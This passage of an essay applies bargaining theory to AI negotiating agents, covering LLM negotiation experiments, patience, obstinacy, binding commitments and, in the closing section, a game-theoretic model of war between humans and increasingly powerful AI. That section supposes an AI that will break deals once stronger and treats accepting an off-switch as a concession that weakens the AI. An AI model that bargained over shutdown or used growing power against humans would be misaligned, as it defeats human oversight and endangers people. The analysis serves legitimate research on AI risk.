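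Outcomes also depended on which company made the model. In self-play, buyers got 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models; with Qwen3-Max they got 91%. Rubinstein's formula gives buyers an average of 43% over the same settings, whichever company trained the agents. The three providers ranked in the same order when the researchers removed natural-language messages, and also when they removed discounting. Without discounting, backward induction from the known ten-round limit would favour whoever proposes last, regardless of provider.

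Self-play doesn't show how a model will do against a different one. Google's Gemini-3-Pro split almost evenly with itself, but against the other two flagships it took 67% as a buyer and 48% as a seller. Qwen3-Max kept 27% as a seller. Within OpenAI's family, the stronger model did better in both roles, which agrees with the bicycle sale in *Project Deal*. Across companies, however, a model's capability rank didn't predict its share. In *GLEE*, Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2024) found a similar dependence on the opponent among 13 models in more than 80,000 games, including games based on Rubinstein's. No model was best on any of their measures.

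Gemini's success also shows that an agent can bargain well without playing the equilibrium. Of the three flagship models, it deviated furthest from the benchmark as a buyer. It opened by claiming 82–92% of the surplus, and its opponents conceded more than the theory predicts.

### How strong the effect of patience is

Within self-play, the factors the experiment varied (announced patience, model tier, buyer type and order of play) together explained only about 15% of the total variation in the buyer's share. Patience alone explained about 14%, accounting for 90% of the explained variation. Patience therefore affected the average split but was a poor predictor of any single negotiation's outcome.

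The researchers also tested which discount factor in the agent's prompt earned the principal most when the other side's factor was 0.9. They tried 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, and valued each deal using the principal's own discount factor. When that factor was 0.9, the 0.9 prompt was best on average for all nine models as sellers. When it was 0.7, the 0.9 prompt overstated the principal's patience but was still best for seven of the nine. This is good evidence for Rubinstein's prediction that more patient bargainers get better deals.

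The evidence from buyers is weaker. When the true discount factor was 0.9, only four models earned the most with the 0.9 prompt, and the other five earned more when the prompt understated the principal's patience. When the true factor was 0.7, three models did best with a prompt that overstated patience, four with one that matched it and two with one that understated it. In Rubinstein's equilibrium, a higher discount factor never hurts because agreement is immediate. Real agents haggle, so a patient buyer may lose more from delay than it gains in price. No prompt went above 0.9, so these results also don't show whether principals would gain by stating a discount factor closer to 1.

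An older study, *LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024), seemed to find a closer match with the formula. Two copies of Gemini 1.0 Ultra haggled over a price, each knowing the other's limit. The prompts described patience only in words. The seller always made the first offer, and took about 78% of the surplus when both agents were "busy" and about 63% when both were "patient". If both sides have the same discount factor δ, Rubinstein's formula gives the first mover 1/(1 + δ) of the surplus, so Deng and colleagues inferred discount factors of 0.28 and 0.59.

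Any seller's share between 50% and 100% corresponds to some discount factor, so the inference can't fail. A habit of favouring sellers would fit the results equally well if it grew stronger under time pressure. The opening price could also explain them, because the sellers in the published transcripts start far above the buyer's limit, and a buyer in a hurry may give up before haggling the price down. Letting the buyer open would separate the explanations, since the formula would then give the buyer the 78%. In the newer self-play experiments, the opener had almost no advantage, while the split between buyers and sellers varied widely by provider. This makes a habit tied to the role more plausible than the inferred discount factors.

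### Whether better reasoning leads to Rubinstein's split

There is some reason to expect more capable agents to come closer to the equilibrium. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the oldest models captured 91.0% of the undiscounted surplus, the middle tier 96.4% and the flagships 98.9%. The flagships wrote better contracts but took the most rounds, and after discounting they captured 65.3%, about the same as the oldest models' 65.4%. More reasoning effort in GPT-5.2 shortened the talks and raised the discounted total but did not change the split. So there is some evidence that further progress will reduce delay, but little that it will move the shares towards Rubinstein's formula. The newest model in these experiments is GPT-5.4, from early 2026, and later models may behave differently.

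Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, reaches a more hopeful theoretical conclusion about agents that play the same game repeatedly. Each agent infers the other's strategy from past moves, samples one hypothesis in proportion to its probability and plays a best reply to it. If the true strategy is among the hypotheses and the evidence eventually rules out every alternative that calls for different play, the agents end up close to a Nash equilibrium without special training in strategy.

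That result doesn't single out Rubinstein's split, which requires subgame perfection and so depends on how each party would respond to offers that nobody makes. Kang proves convergence only along the path that play takes. Two copies of GPT-5.4 that always open with 40 and accept it would never see what follows an offer of 16, so experience would give them no reason to revise their beliefs about it. The theorem also concerns a game that repeats forever, whereas Rubinstein's ends with the first accepted offer. Agents that bargain with the same partner many times have the chance to learn, but they can also reward or punish past behaviour, which can sustain many other divisions.

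## Private information, obstinacy and commitment

### Hidden patience

Rubinstein's formula requires both discount factors, but a bargainer normally knows only its own. Suppose the opener's factor is 0.9 and the responder's is either 0.9 or 0.8, and only the responder knows which. If the opener also knew, it would offer 47.4% to a patient responder (0.9) and 28.6% to an impatient one (0.8). But if an impatient responder could convince the opener that it was patient by refusing 28.6%, it could keep 52.6% when it proposes in the next round. That is worth 42.1% to it now, so it has good reason to refuse.

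Rubinstein (1985), in *A Bargaining Model with Incomplete Information About Time Preferences*, studied a game in which party 2 is either patient or impatient and party 1 doesn't know which. Within the class of equilibria he considered, there is typically only one, and it depends on party 1's initial beliefs about party 2. If party 1 thinks party 2 is probably patient, it should offer the patient type's share straight away. If it thinks party 2 is probably impatient, it may risk a lower offer, which delays agreement if the guess is wrong.

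Short rounds make it easier for an impatient party to pretend to be patient, because it loses less by refusing an offer. *One-Sided Uncertainty and Delay in Reputational Bargaining* models talks in which one party's discount rate is hidden and there is a small chance that a bargainer never moves from a fixed demand. With high probability the talks end almost at once, and the uninformed side gets about what it would get against an opponent known to be the patient type. In an MIT lecture, *Bargaining with Incomplete Information or Reputation*, Wolitzky (2024) adds that if a bargainer can instead be committed to demands that change over time on a set schedule, there is substantial delay and the uninformed side does better.

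If the other side can't inspect an AI agent's prompt, the agent's claim to be patient proves nothing, because an impatient agent could say the same. Waiting is better evidence, but only if the delay would hurt an impatient principal. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a hundred refusals ten seconds apart reduce the value of a share by less than two millionths, so a fast agent may have to stay silent for weeks to prove its patience.

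### Hidden values

A party may also hide what the deal is worth to it. Suppose a good is worth nothing to the seller and anything from $0 to $1 to the buyer, with every value equally likely. Only the buyer knows the value. The seller names a price each round, and both sides have the same discount factor.

A seller who could make only one offer would ask 50 cents. With repeated offers, the opening price in the equilibrium Wolitzky presents is 24 cents at a discount factor of 0.9, 9 cents at 0.99 and 1 cent at 0.9999. With one offer a day and a discount rate of 5% a year, it is about 1.2 cents. If both sides knew that the good was worth $1 to the buyer, the price in Rubinstein's model with equally patient parties and short rounds would be about 50 cents.

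The price collapses because the seller can't commit to keeping it high. After a refusal, the seller infers that the buyer's value is probably low and cuts the price. The buyer foresees this and holds out. The seller can also skip a planned price at any point and go straight to the next one. This brings all later sales forward, but the buyer types who would have bought at the skipped price pay slightly less. When rounds are short, few types buy in any one round, so the seller gains by cutting faster unless almost no profit remains to bring forward.

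The Coase conjecture, named after the economist Ronald Coase, is that as the time between offers shrinks, the price falls to the lowest value the buyer might have and the sale happens almost immediately. This holds in every equilibrium if that lowest value is above the seller's cost, but otherwise it needs a further condition. Gul, Sonnenschein and Wilson (1986), in *Foundations of Dynamic Monopoly and the Coase Conjecture*, proved it for stationary strategies, in which the buyer's response to a new lowest price doesn't depend on earlier prices. Without that condition, a patient seller can earn almost as much as from a single binding price, because both sides expect that if the seller cuts the price any faster, it will quickly fall to the buyer's lowest possible value.

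Here, faster offers give the informed buyer nearly everything, so they don't always lead equally patient parties to an even split. The buyer should keep this advantage even if it can make offers, provided it can stay silent without the seller drawing conclusions from its silence.

An outside option reverses the result. Suppose the buyer can leave at any time for a deal elsewhere that is worth something to it. The seller will never charge less than the lowest value among the buyers who are still waiting, so a buyer with that value gains nothing by waiting and should already have left. The same reasoning applies to the next lowest value, and so on, until nobody waits for a price cut. The seller can therefore charge the monopoly price from the start. A purchasing agent that can switch suppliers in seconds may end up worse off than if it could not leave.

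Private information also weakens the claim that patience always helps. In *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, Cramton (1984) found that high delay costs put a bargainer at a disadvantage when the possible gains from trade are uniformly distributed, but he noted that Fudenberg and Tirole constructed a two-period case in which a player can benefit from a higher delay cost.

### Obstinate types

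Rubinstein's parties are also certain that the other side will accept any offer worth more than waiting. Abreu and Gul's *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000) removes that certainty. In its model, each party might be an obstinate type, which demands a fixed share and never accepts less. A rational party can gain by imitating this type. If it changes its demand, it reveals that it is rational, and when offers are frequent it then gets little more than it would by accepting the other side's terms, so in effect it can only hold out or give in.

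Suppose party i demands αi and party j demands αj, and the two add up to more than 1. While j holds out, it loses interest on the 1 − αi that it could take now. If i gives in, j gains αi + αj − 1. For j to be indifferent between waiting and giving in, i must give in at the rate

λi = rj(1 − αi) / (αi + αj − 1).

The longer a party holds out, the more likely it seems to be obstinate. If party i has an initial chance z of being obstinate and doesn't give in at the start, the other side becomes certain that it is obstinate at time −ln(z)/λi. In equilibrium, both sides must become certain at the same time, because a rational party gives in as soon as it is sure the other never will. If the two times differ, the party with the longer one must give in at the start with some probability.

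If two parties each demand 60% of a surplus, have a 1% chance of being obstinate and discount the future at 5% a year, each gives in at a rate of 10% a year. Half of all standoffs end within about three and a half years, but a standoff can last 46. A rational party expects 40% of the surplus, the same as it would get by giving in at once. Two rational parties therefore expect 80% between them, and the other 20% is lost to delay.

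If a human discounted at 3% a year and an AI at 0.1%, with the same demands and the same chance of obstinacy, the human would concede at once with a probability of about 99%. Without an initial concession, the human would take 77 years to become certain that the AI was obstinate, while the AI would take about 2,300 years to become certain that the human was. The human could avoid having to concede at the start only if the AI already thought the human was at least 86% likely to be obstinate.

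Patience still helps in this example, but the AI gets 60% instead of the 96.8% in Rubinstein's short-round limit because 60% is the only demand it can imitate. Abreu and Gul show that if obstinate types exist for nearly every possible demand, and the chance of obstinacy falls towards zero at the same rate on both sides, delay disappears and the split approaches Rubinstein's limit.

Both conditions matter. If two equally patient parties can imitate only the type that insists on 60%, each still expects a 40% share, however rare that type is. Convergence to the limit can also be slow. With discount rates of 5% and 4% and both sides demanding 60%, the less patient party gives in at once with 60% probability when the chance of obstinacy is 1%, and with 94% probability when it is one in a million. For AI agents, the chance of obstinacy may be higher than 1%. Any principal can make an agent obstinate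 by instructing it never to go below a certain price, and many have ordinary commercial reasons to do so.

Obstinacy also removes an advantage that a fast agent would have under complete information. In Rubinstein's game, a party does better if it can make a counter-offer sooner than the other side. If a human and an AI have the same discount rate, but the human needs a day to make a counter-offer and the AI needs ten seconds, the AI gets about 99.99% of the surplus. In Abreu and Gul's model, the timing of offers has no effect as long as both sides can make them frequently. Wolitzky points out that the limiting split is the same even if one party makes offers a hundred times as often as the other.

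People do some of what this theory predicts. In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) introduced obstinate types into laboratory bargaining and found that other participants imitated them. Wolitzky writes that bargainers outside the laboratory compromise more often than the theory predicts and seldom give in completely.

### Binding demands

Unlike an obstinate type, which can't be flexible, a rational party might choose to bind itself to a demand. Once party 1 has done so, party 2 faces a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and party 2's patience no longer affects the split. Thomas Schelling argued in 1956 that bargaining is largely a struggle to make such commitments first.

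Bargaining can fail when both sides commit to their demands. In a 1982 model by Vincent Crawford, each party makes a demand, then privately learns how much it would lose by backing down. If the demands are incompatible and both parties would lose too much by backing down, they reach no deal, even though each may have had good reason to make its demand.

In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023), the penalty for backing down grows with the size of the concession. Suppose party 1 demands 80% and party 2 demands 60%, so their demands overlap by 40 points. If neither backs down, both get nothing. With a penalty of 0.6 points for each point of overlap, either party would lose 24 points by accepting the other's terms. Party 2 would receive only 20 points by conceding, so it stands firm, while party 1 would receive 40, so it gives in. Party 1's larger demand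 works against it because it leaves party 2 with nothing to gain by conceding. If the penalty rises to 1.2 points for each point of overlap, conceding would lose either party 48 points, more than it would receive, so both stand firm and get nothing.

Dutta's full model allows further rounds. If the parties never settle on a plan that both would rather renegotiate, they agree immediately. As the penalties for backing down become prohibitive, the split comes to depend on the parties' discount factors and the relative size of their penalties. Patience therefore still affects the division, but Rubinstein's formula leaves out these penalties. Backing down might embarrass a human negotiator, but it may be impossible for an AI agent whose software blocks any payment above a limit.

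### Commitments that depend on the other side's program

AI agents might also commit to rules instead of fixed demands. In DiGiovanni's model, each agent eventually binds itself to a program that decides what to demand based on information about the other agent's program. One such program demands everything if it can prove that the other will give in, and otherwise accepts no less than half. Before choosing a program, an agent can make partial commitments, develop new abilities, or open and close the channels through which it learns about the other's commitments.

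Reading the other side's program before choosing its own can put an agent at a disadvantage. Suppose Alice has registered her program on a server and Bob can read it before choosing his. Reading it lets him avoid an incompatible demand. But Alice can anticipate this and add a clause that demands more from anyone who looked first, since a reader is likely to adapt. Bob may therefore prefer to commit without looking and accept some risk of conflict, and Alice has the same incentive. The other side can also exploit a program that lowers its demand whenever it detects a clash.

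Even highly capable agents may not predict each other well enough to avoid a clash. They could study each other's past behaviour, but those choices may have involved lower stakes and beliefs that have since changed. They could also assume that the other side reasons as they do and will settle on the same fair split, but two agents who share a theory of rational choice can still apply it to different evidence or describe the same problem differently. The assumption is most plausible for two copies of one model with nearly identical instructions, and much less plausible for agents from rival companies.

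DiGiovanni doesn't assume that the agents reach a Nash equilibrium. This departs further from Rubinstein than obstinacy does, because a model with obstinate agents still has an equilibrium to calculate. But DiGiovanni's model also makes the strong assumptions that every commitment is fully credible and that the agents have no private information. An agent's commitments aren't fully credible if nobody else can check its prompt.

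A partial remedy is a safe Pareto improvement, a conditional commitment that changes how the parties play and is guaranteed to leave everyone at least as well off. For example, two states that would otherwise fight over a territory could hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of winning as the war. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* describes programs that achieve something similar without a prior agreement. Each program works out the default outcome. If that outcome is bad for both sides and both programs allow renegotiation, they replace it with a better one.

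Reducing the harm from failed negotiations could encourage both sides to demand more. The programs guard against this by renegotiating only if the other side bargains as it would have done had renegotiation been impossible. Under some further assumptions, including simultaneous and perfectly credible commitments, each agent has an incentive to use such a program and does at least as well as it would under the efficient deal it likes least.

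That guarantee can be modest. If two nations can divide a territory worth 100 in any way, each one's least favourite efficient deal leaves it with nothing. If a war would leave each 50 worse off, the guarantee spares both that loss, but they may still forfeit the whole 100. In Rubinstein's game, parties who never agree get nothing, the same as in their least favourite efficient deal, so the guarantee adds no protection.

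### Deals that the growing side cannot promise to keep

Even parties who know everything about each other can fail to agree if one of them is becoming more powerful. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) applies models of war by the political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell to humans and AI systems roughly as powerful as humans. In the basic model, the two sides either divide a surplus or fight for all of it, and fighting destroys part of it. If each side has a 50% chance of winning and war destroys 20% of the surplus, each expects 40% from fighting, so both do better with any peaceful split that gives each more than 40%.

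The difficulty arises when the odds of winning a war will change. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, considers a case where the parties divide a new surplus in every period and the winner of a war keeps what remains from then on. Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of winning now and will have a 70% chance from the next period, and war destroys 20% of the surplus. If the human side fights now, it expects 56% of the surplus in every period. If it waits, the AI will accept no less than the 56% it could expect from fighting later, which leaves the human side with 44%.

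The AI can offer the human side the entire surplus in the first period as compensation. A patient AI would do so, since it gives up one period in return for a stronger position in all the others. But if the human side's per-period discount factor is above about 0.79, one good period isn't enough, and the human side prefers to fight. A permanent deal giving the human side 60% would leave both better off than an immediate war, from which the AI expects only 24%, but the AI can't be trusted to keep that deal once it is stronger.

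Patience brings a larger share in Rubinstein's game, but it can prevent a deal when power is shifting toward the AI. A patient human side cares more about the later periods, when it will be weak. An AI that gains power by waiting may not be hurt by delay at all. Rubinstein assumes that delay hurts both parties and that the balance of power stays constant, and neither assumption holds in that case.

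How fast the odds shift matters more than how far they shift in total. If the parties are patient enough, Powell's condition for conflict is that the shift in the odds during one period, multiplied by the fraction of the surplus that survives a war, exceeds the fraction destroyed. In this example war destroys 0.2 of the surplus, so a jump of 40 percentage points meets the condition, since 0.4 × 0.8 is 0.32. Ten steps of 4 points don't, because each contributes only 0.032, and the parties can adjust the split as the odds shift.

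Goldstein gives three reasons to expect AI power to grow, perhaps suddenly: more computing power and data, abilities that appear suddenly during scaling, and AI systems that improve AI systems. Some deals would also shift power. Accepting an off-switch would weaken an AI in every later negotiation, while permission to improve itself would strengthen it. Goldstein proposes limits on capability growth and better measurement of what AI systems can do, which would also reduce disagreements about who would win.

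The credible commitments in DiGiovanni's model could also help here. It is dangerous if both sides can bind themselves to demanding 80%, but the same ability would let an AI that is growing stronger bind itself to giving humans 60%. This would work only if humans could verify the commitment before the AI became strong enough to break it.
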